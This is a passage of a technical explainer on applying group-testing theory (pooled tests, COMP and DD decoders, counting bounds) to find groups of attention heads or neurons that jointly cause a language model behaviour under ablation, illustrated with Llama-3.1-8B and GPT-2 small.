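# Group testing for finding neural network components that jointly cause a behaviour

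## Pooled tests and ablation: the background

Group testing is a family of methods for finding a few responsible items among many by testing them in pools instead of one at a time. It began as a way to reduce the number of blood tests, and people have since used it in biology, communications and data science, wherever one test can cover many items and few of the items matter. Neural networks are a newer application. To find which parts of a network produce a behaviour, researchers switch parts off, one at a time or several at once, and check whether the behaviour persists. Some behaviours are harder to trace because they disappear only when several parts are off together. A large network has far too many combinations of parts to try them all, so researchers need to know whether well-chosen pools can find the right combination in a feasible number of runs.

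### Dorfman's blood tests

During the Second World War, the United States tested every man called up for military service for syphilis, using one laboratory analysis per man. *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) proposed mixing blood samples from several men, for example five, and analysing the mixture. If the result is negative, one analysis has cleared all five men. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each of the five men separately.

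How much work pooling saves depends on how rare the infection is. If a share p of the men carry it and each pool holds s men, the expected number of analyses per man is 1/s + 1 − (1 − p)^s. The 1/s is each man's share of the pooled analysis, and the rest is the chance that his pool tests positive and he needs a retest. At a prevalence of 1%, the best pool size is 11, which saves about 80% of the analyses needed for individual testing. The best possible saving falls to 28% at a prevalence of 15% and to 1% at 30%. Dorfman drew two conditions from this: the defect must be rare, and observing a group must take less work than observing its members separately. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, since running a model with 300 parts switched off takes about as long as running it with one part off.

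Retesting everyone in a positive pool is wasteful. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, credit Sobel and Groll with the improvement that most later schemes build on, which is to keep splitting the pool. Suppose exactly one of eight items, A to H, is responsible. The first test pools A, B, C and D. If it is negative, the responsible item is among E, F, G and H, so the second test pools E and F. If that is positive, the third test checks E alone, and a negative result leaves only F. This takes three tests, whereas testing items one at a time could take seven. Each doubling of the number of items adds one test, so 1,024 items take ten.

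### Switching off parts of a network

From here on, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off separately. It may be an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), a neuron (a single number inside a layer) or an edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another). Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for anything from a neuron up to a whole layer. The choice of unit limits what a search can find, since a search over heads can return only sets of heads. Researchers make that choice partly for convenience. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads and layers, because one neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things.

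Ablation means replacing a component's output and letting the rest of the model run. The replacement may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and the result can depend on which is used. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%. Giving them the values they took on other capital questions left the lead almost unchanged. These neurons' outputs were nearly the same whatever the country, so zeroing them removed something the model relies on but, as far as Yavuz could tell, no information about the particular capital.

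A pool is a set of components that a researcher ablates together, and a test is one evaluation of the model with one pool ablated. The running example is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, 1,024 in all. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched this model for the heads responsible for its mathematical ability. For each test, they zeroed some heads and gave the model 100 school-maths problems, which takes time and compute.

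The outcome of such a test is a number, which we call the behaviour metric. It might be the share of problems the model gets right, or the model's lead for one answer over another. Basic group testing needs a yes or a no, so the researcher sets a cut-off and counts a test as positive, meaning that the behaviour is gone, when the metric falls below it. Some metrics have a natural cut-off. Yavuz also used a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, and counted the answer as flipped once the lead for Scar over Simba dropped below zero. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, likewise asked whether the model's top answer changed. Accuracy has no natural cut-off, so the researcher has to decide how large a loss counts, such as a third or a half.

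Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, objects that these cut-offs are often arbitrary and turn graded effects into an artificial division between causes and non-causes. Dorfman had already faced the practical problem of choosing a cut-off. For example, a factory might pool samples from n batches of a chemical and measure the average impurity. Retesting whenever the average exceeds 1/n of the permitted impurity lets no bad batch through, but triggers many needless retests. A higher cut-off saves work but lets a few bad batches through, and Dorfman knew of no simple general rule for setting it. Ablation has the same difficulty, since with a lenient cut-off a large pool can test positive because small, unrelated damage adds up.

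With the cut-off fixed, we can define a joint cause as a minimal ablation set, which is a set of components whose joint ablation removes the behaviour, while ablating any smaller part of the set does not. Yavuz used the same definition and, with only 12 neurons to test, could measure all 4,096 subsets. On the Lion King riddle in the model Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons, so testing the neurons one, two or three at a time would not have revealed a flip.

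### Causes with a substitute

The standard search ablates each component alone and keeps the ones with a large effect. On the running example, that takes 1,024 tests. Mueller uses an old example from the philosophy of causation to explain what this search misses. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once. Removing only one throw, whichever it is, doesn't stop the bottle from breaking, so by the test of removing one thing at a time, neither throw broke it.

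Suppose two attention heads, A and B, take the place of the rocks. Both push the model towards the right answer, and a later layer that takes their output as input is close to its maximum response when either is active. With both on, the model's lead for the right answer is 5.0. With only A or only B off, it is 4.8, and with both off it is −1. If the cut-off is zero, the two single tests are negative and only the joint test is positive. A and B together form a minimal ablation set, but the one-at-a-time search returns nothing.

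A greedy search only partly fixes this. It ablates each head on its own, selects the one whose ablation does the most damage, and repeats the round with that head still ablated. Bair and colleagues put the number of tests at 5,120 for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B. If the search picked A in the first round, it would find B in the second. But ablating A alone causes a dip of 0.2, and among 1,024 heads there will usually be unrelated ones that cause a bigger dip.

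Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown such exact, simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, although backup heads, which take over only after another head is switched off, were already known. Mueller thought that effects would more often add up, so that every component would have some measurable effect of its own. Later measurements fall somewhere between exact redundancy and additive effects. On two-step questions like the Lion King one, Yavuz found that the effects of the 12 chosen neurons came close to adding up, with combinations having on average somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' single effects. Even so, in nine of the ten questions where the full group flipped Qwen3-1.7B's answer, none of the 12 neurons could flip it alone. In those nine questions, every single-neuron test is negative, although the model's lead may already have shrunk.

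Ablating a large group at once avoids the problem of substitutes, but a positive result for the whole group does not show which of its members were needed. Lietzow and colleagues gave vision-language models a picture of, for example, a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are. A small group of heads supported the answer from memory, red, and ablating the whole group made the models give the colour in the picture instead in 68% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Finding out which heads were needed requires ablating parts of the group as well.

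The obvious remedy, testing combinations of heads, takes too long because there are so many. With 1,024 heads, there are 523,776 pairs, 178,433,024 triples and about 9.3 trillion sets of five. At ten seconds per test, one machine would need two months to test all the pairs and 56 years to test all the triples.

### Fixed plans, adaptive plans and kinds of success

In an adaptive scheme, the researcher can use the outcomes so far to choose each new pool, as in the halving example. In a non-adaptive scheme, the researcher fixes every pool before testing begins. This plan is called the design, and the procedure that works out the answer from the full list of outcomes is called the decoder. Non-adaptive schemes suit anyone with many processors, because all the tests can run at the same time.

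They also differ in what counts as success. Exact recovery in the worst case means that the scheme identifies the right set, whichever set that is. Recovery with high probability allows a small chance of failure, over the random choice of pools or over which components are responsible. Aldridge and colleagues show that when each responsible item makes a test positive by itself, the number of tests in a non-adaptive scheme with a worst-case guarantee must grow at least with the square of the number of responsible items, until testing every item individually takes no more tests. If rare failures are acceptable, the number of tests can grow roughly in proportion to the number of responsible items.

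### The counting bound

To be certain of the answer, any of these schemes needs at least log₂ M yes-or-no tests, where M is the number of possible answers (523,776 for one unknown pair of heads). T tests can produce at most 2^T different sequences of outcomes, and if two possible answers lead to the same sequence, no decoder can tell them apart. So 2^T must be at least M. Choosing each test based on earlier outcomes does not lower this limit, because T two-way branchings still lead to at most 2^T endpoints.

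Finding one unknown pair among 1,024 heads takes at least 19 tests. There are 523,776 possible pairs, which is more than 2^18 (262,144) but just under 2^19 (524,288). The table gives the minimum number of tests for other cases with 1,024 heads.

| What is unknown | Possible answers | Least number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 1,024 | 10 |
| One pair | 523,776 | 19 |
| One triple | 178,433,024 | 28 |
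| Two different pairs | about 137 billion | 37 |
| Five single heads | about 9.3 trillion | 44 |

Tolerating errors lowers the floor very little. A decoder gives one answer for each sequence of outcomes, so with T tests it can correctly identify at most 2^T of the M possibilities. If all M are equally likely beforehand, the chance of success is at most 2^T/M, a bound that Aldridge and colleagues trace to earlier work by Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge. Each test removed below the floor halves this bound. For the unknown pair, the bound is about one half with 18 tests and about 6% with 15.

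These numbers are small next to half a million pairs, but they are only lower bounds, and the counting argument gives no method for reaching them. To reach the bound, every test would have to split the remaining possibilities about evenly. Whether any pool does that depends on the response model, the rule for which pools give a positive test. For five heads that each break the behaviour alone, the bound is 44 tests. Repeated halving comes close, since it finds one responsible head in ten tests and therefore all five in 50. Dorfman's two rounds, with the best pool size, need at most about 143.

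A jointly responsible pair is harder to find. If the researcher is willing to ablate only two heads at a time, each test checks a single pair, and the worst case is 523,775 tests, though the lower bound is still 19. Larger pools cover more pairs, but the halving method no longer works without changes. If the researcher ablates the first 512 heads in one test and the other 512 in the next, both tests come back negative for about half of all possible pairs, because one member is in each half.

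## What one ablation test reveals about joint causes

Unlike a negative pooled blood test, which clears everyone in the pool, a negative ablation test does not rule out any single head as a member of a jointly responsible pair. What a test reveals depends on how the responsible components work together. Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, can describe this exactly.

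### The outcome as a Boolean function

Each test ablates a set S of components, and f(S) is 1 if the test is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the running example, f has 1,024 inputs, one per head, each equal to 1 if the head is off and 0 if it is on. Once the researcher has chosen the model, the prompts, the replacement values and the cut-off, f is fixed, and each test gives its value for one of the 2^1024 possible pools. Learning theorists call such a test a membership query. In *On Exact Learning of d-Monotone Functions* (2025), an algorithm chooses an input and receives the unknown function's value there.

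If f could be any function, a researcher could test every pool but one and still know nothing about the last. Every search therefore needs some assumption about f. The most common one is that f is monotone, meaning that ablating more components never brings the behaviour back. In symbols, if S is a subset of T, then f(S) ≤ f(T). This is a strong assumption, since only 168 of the 65,536 possible functions on four components are monotone.

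If the response is monotone, one test also determines the results of many others. Every larger pool that contains a positive pool is positive, and every smaller pool inside a negative pool is negative. When both halves of the 1,024 heads test negative, each test rules out the 130,816 pairs within its half. The remaining 262,144 pairs, which have one head in each half, are about half of all possible pairs and still include every head.

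### Minimal ablation sets describe a monotone response

If the response is monotone, a test is positive exactly when its pool contains at least one whole minimal ablation set. A minimal ablation set is positive by definition, so by monotonicity every pool that contains it is positive too. Conversely, any positive pool can be reduced to a minimal ablation set by removing components one at a time for as long as the test stays positive. When removing any remaining component would make the test negative, monotonicity implies that every smaller subset is negative too, so the remaining set is minimal.

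Suppose the minimal ablation sets are {A, B} and {C}. Then the test is positive if A and B are both off, or if C is off, which gives the formula (A AND B) OR C. Each minimal ablation set forms one AND term, and OR joins the terms. Logicians call such a formula a monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form). *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) notes that every monotone function has exactly one such formula without superfluous terms. Anyone who knows all the minimal ablation sets can therefore predict the outcome of every test.

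Finding the formula is an established problem. Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), in *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, note that it is equivalent to learning a hidden hypergraph. The hypergraph is an unknown list of groups of items, and each test checks whether a chosen set contains a whole group. In chemistry, for example, a mixture reacts only if it contains all the ingredients of some reaction. They measure the difficulty by the number of groups and the size of the largest, so one redundant pair of heads counts as a single group of size two.

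Without monotonicity, the formula can predict the wrong test result. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with six components, each of which outputs 0 or 1. The network answers 1 if an odd number of them output 1. Components 2 and 3 always have the same output, so they cancel out. Ablating only component 2 leaves component 3 with nothing to cancel it, so the network's answer is sometimes wrong. Ablating both makes the answer right again. Since {2} and {3} are both minimal ablation sets, the formula predicts a positive test for the pool {2, 3}, but the test is negative. Real networks also have components whose ablation restores a behaviour, which the section on noisy and misleading outcomes covers.

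A positive test can be defined so that the response is always monotone. Each component has a range of permitted replacement values that includes its original value, and a pool counts as positive if any combination of permitted values removes the behaviour. Adding a component to a positive pool then cannot make it negative, because the new component can keep its original value. Hadad and colleagues prove a result of this type for circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out a behaviour. This test takes much longer because software has to check a continuous range of values instead of running the model once. On small networks that read handwritten digits, it took about 12 minutes per circuit, compared with a tenth of a second for ordinary zero ablation. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current checking software cannot handle the leading models.

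### Why "and" turns into "or"

Ablating a network swaps the AND and OR in the network's own logic, and newcomers often confuse the two. Suppose a behaviour needs two heads, because head A finds a name in the prompt and head B copies it to the output. Ablating either head breaks the behaviour, so the test is positive if A *or* B is off. If A and B instead both copy the name and one copy is enough, the behaviour disappears only if A *and* B are off.

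| Heads ablated | Heads left on | Behaviour needs A and B | A or B suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | survives | survives |
| A | B | disappears | survives |
| B | A | disappears | survives |
| A and B | None | disappears | disappears |

This is De Morgan's law from elementary logic: "not (A and B)" means the same as "not A, or not B".

The table also covers keep-only tests, in which the researcher ablates everything except a chosen set. A keep-only test on one set is the same run of the model as an ablation test on all the other components. The behaviour that needs both heads survives when A *and* B are on, and the behaviour with a substitute survives when A *or* B is on. These conditions match how the network combines the heads. Ablation tests swap them, because the first behaviour fails when A *or* B is ablated and the second fails only when A *and* B are ablated.

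It follows that the two tests suit different joint causes. If a behaviour needs all of five heads, ablating one head at a time reveals each of them, whereas a keep-only test succeeds only if it keeps all five. If any of the five suffices, keeping one head at a time reveals each of them, and an ablation test is positive only if its pool contains all five. (More generally, every set that suffices on its own shares at least one component with every minimal ablation set, a relation that the next-but-one section uses.)

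Keep-only tests are hard to carry out on a whole network, although they seem to solve the problem of substitutes. Keeping only head A in Llama-3.1-8B means ablating the other 1,023 heads, including those the model needs to process any prompt. The behaviour would disappear whether or not A was a sufficient copy.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a narrower version that avoids this. For example, the two prompts might be "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In noising, which is an ablation test, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites some components with their values from the Louvre prompt, and checks which replacements break the answer "Rome". In denoising, the researcher runs the Louvre prompt, pastes in some values from the Colosseum prompt, and checks which ones restore "Rome". Denoising resembles a keep-only test,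 but the components that deal with English grammar or with locations in general work normally in both runs, so the method finds only components whose values depend on which landmark the prompt names.

Denoising also differs from a true keep-only test because it can make a late component look sufficient when it depends on earlier ones. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head passes the word "Nobel" to a later neuron, which combines it with "Peace" and promotes "Prize". Pasting in only the neuron's value from the intact run restores the answer, because the model computed that value while the head was working. In a keep-only test with the neuron on and the head off, the neuron would not receive "Nobel", and the behaviour would disappear.

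Testing one component at a time can miss some joint causes, whether the researcher ablates that component or keeps only that component. Suppose a model can produce an answer by two pathways, one needing A₁ and A₂ and the other needing B₁ and B₂. Ablating any one component leaves a pathway intact, and keeping only one leaves neither pathway complete, so all eight single-component tests are uninformative. The minimal ablation sets are the four pairs with one member from each pathway, such as {A₁, B₂}, and finding them requires testing combinations.

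### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Most automatic methods for finding circuits apply noising to edges instead of heads. The procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), known as ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards. It replaces the value on one edge at a time and compares the new output with the original. If the change is small, ACDC keeps the replacement for the rest of the search.

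Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, examined which joint causes such methods find. They look at a component, the receiver, that takes input from several earlier components, the senders, and distinguish three cases:

- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are on.
- In an OR gate, one sender is enough for the receiver's full effect.
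- In an ADDER gate, each sender adds its own share of the effect.

These names refer to the network's logic, which is reversed in an ablation test. Turning off an OR gate requires ablating all of its inputs (an AND condition), while ablating any one input is enough to turn off an AND gate (an OR condition).

Chen and colleagues separate the gates by running a discovery method once with noising and once with denoising, which at most doubles the computation. Noising finds edges that matter when they alone are off, and denoising finds edges that matter when they alone are on. An edge found only by noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising to an OR gate, and one found by both to an ADDER gate.

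They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The table gives the effect on the output for an example of each gate with two incoming edges, measured as KL divergence, which is how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

| Edges ablated | AND gate | OR gate | ADDER gate |
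|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| First only | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Second only | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The examples fit the definitions closely. Ablating one edge of the OR gate changes almost nothing, but this is partly a result of the sorting rule, which puts an edge in the OR group only if noising has missed it. The fall from 0.27 to zero when both edges are off is better evidence of real redundancy.

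The share of each gate depended heavily on the discovery method. In circuits of 5,000 edges for the Mary-and-John task, ACDC gave roughly similar shares of AND, OR and ADDER edges, between 30% and 41% each. EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep by optimisation, gave 57% ADDER edges and between 18% and 25% each of AND and OR edges. With EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, about a fifth were OR edges. EdgePruning and EAP favour edges with large individual effects, so they are less likely to include OR edges. These figures therefore do not establish how common redundancy is in GPT-2 small, although all three methods found a good deal of it.

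With noising alone, the same methods find OR gates only in part, or not at all. Suppose edges A₁ and A₂ form an OR gate. ACDC switches off A₁, which changes nothing, so it leaves A₁ off. When it switches off A₂, the effect disappears, so it keeps A₂. Which edge it keeps depends on the order of the search. EdgePruning also tends to keep just one, since a second edge makes the circuit larger without making it more accurate. EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others on, so both effects look negligible and it finds neither edge.

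Two of Chen and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. For ACDC circuits of 5,000 edges, the average difference was 127 edges greater with noising alone than with noising and denoising combined, as one would expect if noising picks an arbitrary member of each OR gate. They also removed whole circuits from the model and tested whether it could still do the task. After they removed a 5,000-edge EAP circuit, accuracy was 29% if noising alone had selected the edges, 13% with denoising alone, and 9% with the combined method. Most of the drop from 29% to 9% therefore came from the edges that noising misses.

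The method has limits for finding minimal ablation sets. It sorts edges correctly only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for example, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method misclassifies them as AND edges. Chen and colleagues also note that the method cannot identify XOR gates, such as the cancelling components in the toy network above. In addition, a gate describes how several edges affect one receiver, whereas a minimal ablation set concerns the whole behaviour. The members of a redundant pair may feed different receivers, and an OR gate may feed a receiver that has a substitute.

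### Causes that no single ablation reveals

These technical failures reflect an old difficulty about the meaning of "cause". In the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account, one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. Ablating one component at a time applies this criterion directly, so it misses the causes of an overdetermined effect, where each of several causes is sufficient alone, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks broke the bottle. As Mueller notes, Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation, so finding no effect from ablating a single component never proves that the component is not a cause.

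Minimal ablation sets apply Lewis's criterion to groups rather than single events, and the breaking does depend on the two throws taken together. The group must be minimal, because otherwise it could include a bystander and still meet the criterion. Each throw counts as a cause because it belongs to a group with no unnecessary members.

Philosophers call it preemption when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken. Backup heads create a similar situation in neural networks. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help to write the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and eight backup heads can take over from them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three name movers lowers the model's lead for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. If a test is positive only when the lead falls to zero, this one is negative,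 even though its pool contains every name mover. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Measuring single components more precisely cannot solve this. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone, so any score computed from those three quantities must give both the same value. The difference appears only after the main heads are ablated, when ablating the backup has an effect and ablating the irrelevant component still has none.

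Gong and colleagues' method measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are off. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. It needs only two runs per candidate and two shared ones, but the researcher must already know the main heads. When they instead ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. With overdetermination, there may be no main heads to start from, since no member of the group stands out.

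Mueller argues that missing a few causes could be a problem even when there are many candidates, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The missed causes would then not be a random sample, and a researcher could overlook a whole class of mechanisms.

There are theoretical reasons to expect redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a result that training on hierarchically structured data tends to spread predictive information over several components, so the others can compensate if one is lost. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two largely separate sets of edges can each preserve a model's accuracy if their contributions to the output are nearly equal. The theorem does not show how often this near-equality occurs. When it does occur and the two sets share no edges, no single edge is a cause on its own under a monotone response,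 because ablating any one edge leaves at least one set intact.

### Four response models

A list of minimal ablation sets can describe any monotone response, but the list may be very long. Three parallel pathways of ten heads each contain only 30 heads but have 1,000 minimal ablation sets, one for each way of choosing a head from every pathway. Group testing therefore uses simpler response models that match particular structures.

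Which model applies depends partly on the cut-off. In the ADDER gate measured above, ablating one edge reduced the effect from 0.65 to about 0.34. If the researcher counts the behaviour as gone below 0.5, ablating either edge alone gives a positive test. If the cut-off is 0.2, both edges must be ablated. Now suppose five heads each add 1.0 to the model's lead for the right answer and the rest of the network subtracts 2.5, leaving a lead of 2.5. Ablating two heads reduces the lead to 0.5, and ablating three reduces it to −0.5. With a cut-off at zero, the test is positive whenever the pool contains at least three of the five heads, so there are ten minimal ablation sets. This is the threshold model, which is exact only if the contributions are similar, since one unusually strong head could replace two weaker ones in a minimal set.

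The most general model allows any list of specific combinations of components. It fits a behaviour that depends on several functions, each of which any one of several components can perform. If the network needs A or B to find a name, and C, D or E to copy it, the minimal ablation sets are {A, B} and {C, D, E}. The other three models are special cases, and each requires different pools and a different number of tests.

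| Response model | A test is positive when the pool contains | Minimal ablation sets | Network structure that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one component | at least one responsible component | each responsible component alone | a chain of steps, all of them needed |
| Threshold count | at least a fixed number of responsible components | every group of exactly that number | many components adding similar amounts to the same output |
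| One from each pathway | at least one component of every pathway | every choice of one component per pathway | parallel pathways, any of which suffices, each needing all its own components |
| Specific combinations | all of at least one particular set | those particular sets | several needed functions, each with its own group of substitutes |

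## Designs for components that each break the behaviour alone

In the simplest response model, k of the n components each break the behaviour when ablated, and a test is positive if its pool contains at least one of them. Task-specific heads, as Bair and colleagues define them, fit this model, because removing one substantially damages a task while barely affecting unrelated ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, ablating one head at a time finds such heads, and the 1,024 tests take just under three hours at ten seconds each, so pooling only saves time. The response model is still worth examining because most group testing theory concerns it, and a researcher looking for joint causes would probably try its designs and decoders first.

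### Two random designs

A non-adaptive design is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each test and a column for each component. A 1 means that the test's pool includes the component. In a Bernoulli design, each component enters each pool independently with the same probability p. In a constant-column design, each component enters L randomly chosen pools, where L is the same for every component. Theorists usually analyse a near-constant version, which may draw the same pool twice for one component, because this makes the proofs easier and hardly changes the results.

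The constant-column design is usually better because the Bernoulli design leaves some components in too few pools. With 94 pools and p = 1/6, the average head is in about 16 pools, but about three of the 1,024 heads are in six or fewer, so the tests provide little information about them.

The best pool size follows from how much a yes-or-no answer can reveal. If a test is positive with probability q, it yields on average −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information. This is largest, at one bit, when q is one half. Suppose five of the 1,024 heads are responsible. A test on one head is positive 0.5% of the time and yields 0.04 bits. A test on a random half of the heads is positive 97% of the time and yields 0.2 bits. A Bernoulli pool is negative with probability (1 − p)^5, which equals one half when p is about 0.13, so the most informative pools hold about 133 heads. (Whether the model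 still works with so many heads off is a matter for a later section.)

A decoder that ignores part of the information may do better with a different pool size. The COMP decoder, described below, uses only negative tests. A larger pool rules out more heads when it tests negative, but it tests negative less often. The chance that a given irrelevant head is in a particular pool and the pool tests negative is p(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). For five relevant heads, this gives pools of about 171 heads, and 60% of these pools test positive. Aldridge and colleagues show that in the constant-column design, both decoders below work best when about half the tests are positive.

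### Two decoders on eight components

Suppose that, of eight components A to H, C and F each break the behaviour alone. The researcher does not know this and runs six tests.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | positive |
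| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |

COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) clears every component that appears in a negative test and reports the rest. Test 5 clears A, D and G, and test 6 clears B, E and G, so COMP reports C, F and H. C and F are the responsible components. H is a false positive because it appears only in test 3, where F made the outcome positive.

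Definite Defectives, or DD, starts with the same clearing step and then uses the positive tests. If a positive test contains only one remaining candidate, that component must be responsible. B has been cleared, so C is the only candidate in test 2. E has been cleared, so F is the only candidate in test 4. Test 3 has two candidates, F and H, so it doesn't show whether H is responsible. DD treats a component as irrelevant unless a test proves otherwise, so it correctly reports C and F.

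COMP can report irrelevant components, but it never misses a responsible one, because a responsible component cannot appear in a negative test. DD reports a component only if it is the sole remaining candidate in a positive pool, so it never reports an irrelevant one. If both decoders give the same answer, that answer must be correct. DD can miss responsible components, though. For example, if components X, Y and Z are tested in the pools {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z}, and all three tests are positive, every pool has two candidates and DD reports nothing.

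### How many tests the decoders need

COMP succeeds when every irrelevant component has appeared in at least one negative test. In a Bernoulli design with T tests, a given irrelevant component appears in no negative test with probability (1 − p(1 − p)^k)^T. With the best p and a large k, p(1 − p)^k is close to 1/(ek), so the expected number of irrelevant components not ruled out is roughly n·exp(−T/(ek)). This falls to one when T = e·k·ln n, which is about 94 tests for five responsible heads among 1,024.

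Bshouty, Haddad and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019) proved in *Bounds for the Number of Tests in Non-Adaptive Randomized Algorithms* that no choice of p improves on the factor e as n grows. Constant columns do improve on it, reducing the factor from 2.72 to 2.01 for k = 5. The design then needs about 70 tests, with each head in about ten pools.

DD needs fewer tests because it still works with a few irrelevant candidates, as long as each responsible component is the only candidate in at least one pool. The table gives the leading term of each formula for five responsible heads among 1,024.

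| Design and decoder | Leading term | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, COMP | e·k·ln n | 94 |
| Bernoulli, DD | e·k·ln(n/k) | 72 |
| Constant columns, COMP | 2.01·k·ln n | 70 |
| Constant columns, DD | k·ln(n/k)/ln² 2 | 55 |

These formulas hold in the limit of large n and are too optimistic for 1,024 heads. With 94 tests and p = 1/6, the exact expression above gives an average of 1.5 irrelevant heads among COMP's candidates, and COMP returns exactly the right five less than half the time. By the same expression, a success probability of at least 95% requires 144 tests, which is still only about a seventh of the 1,024 single ablations.

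The ranking of the methods is more dependable than the numbers. When Aldridge and colleagues simulated 500 items, ten of them responsible, DD came fairly close to the best decoder they tried and COMP did worse. Constant-column designs improved both DD and COMP.

Choosing p requires a guess at k, which the researcher usually does not know, but a poor guess does only moderate harm. If there are twice as many responsible heads as the researcher assumed, COMP needs about 36% more tests than it would with the right p. If there are half as many, it needs about 21% more.

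### The exact limit for small error

For non-adaptive designs with a small chance of failure, mathematicians now know the best possible number of tests, at least for large n. In *Optimal group testing*, Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019) proved that it is

max{1/ln 2, θ/((1 − θ) ln² 2)} · k ln(n/k),

where θ expresses how common the responsible components are, through k = n^θ. (The formula appears in this form in van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*.) With 1% fewer tests than this, every design and decoder almost always fails once n is large enough. With 1% more, a suitable design and a reasonably fast decoder almost always succeed.

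The first term in the braces is the counting bound, since k ln(n/k)/ln 2 equals k log₂(n/k). The second comes from masking, which happens when every pool that contains a given responsible component also contains another responsible one. The outcomes would be the same if the masked component were irrelevant, so no decoder can tell whether it is responsible. Masking becomes harder to avoid as the number of responsible components rises, and above θ ≈ 0.41 the second term sets the limit. For 1,024 heads, this is about 17 responsible heads. Five responsible heads give θ ≈ 0.23, so only the first term matters.

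For the running example, the formula gives 38 tests, which is too few because the counting bound is 44. The formula omits terms proportional to k, which are negligible when n is huge but not at this size.

Reaching the limit also takes a better decoder than DD when θ is below one half. With constant columns, finding the smallest set of components that explains every outcome is enough, but this search can take exponential time. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues avoid the search with a different design. They arrange the components and tests in a sequence of compartments, and each component enters only pools in nearby compartments. The decoder can then classify the compartments in order, using its results from earlier ones.

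### What adaptive testing adds

Adaptive schemes can find the responsible components with certainty in k log₂(n/k) + O(k) tests, where O(k) is an extra number of tests at most proportional to k. One way is to divide the components into k groups and search each by repeated halving. With 1,024 heads and k = 5, each group has 204 or 205 heads. One test checks whether a group contains a responsible head, and at most eight more find it. The researcher then tests the rest of the group, repeating the search if the result is positive and moving to the next group if it is negative. Finding all five responsible heads takes at most 45 tests, and the final negative test in each group adds five, for a total of at most 50.

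This method gives the right answer even if the number of responsible heads is not five. Halving the full set of heads without knowing the number would take up to 56 tests. The groups help because a pool of 512 heads almost certainly contains one of the five, so the first tests when halving the full set reveal little.

Below θ ≈ 0.41, the number of tests has the same leading term for adaptive and non-adaptive schemes, so for large n the researcher gains almost nothing by waiting for results. Above that threshold, adaptive schemes need fewer tests, but Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that two rounds are enough to get the full benefit. At the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the lower-order terms still matter. The 50 adaptive tests give certainty, whereas the non-adaptive method with COMP and Bernoulli pools needs 144 for 95% confidence.

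### Designs that work for every set

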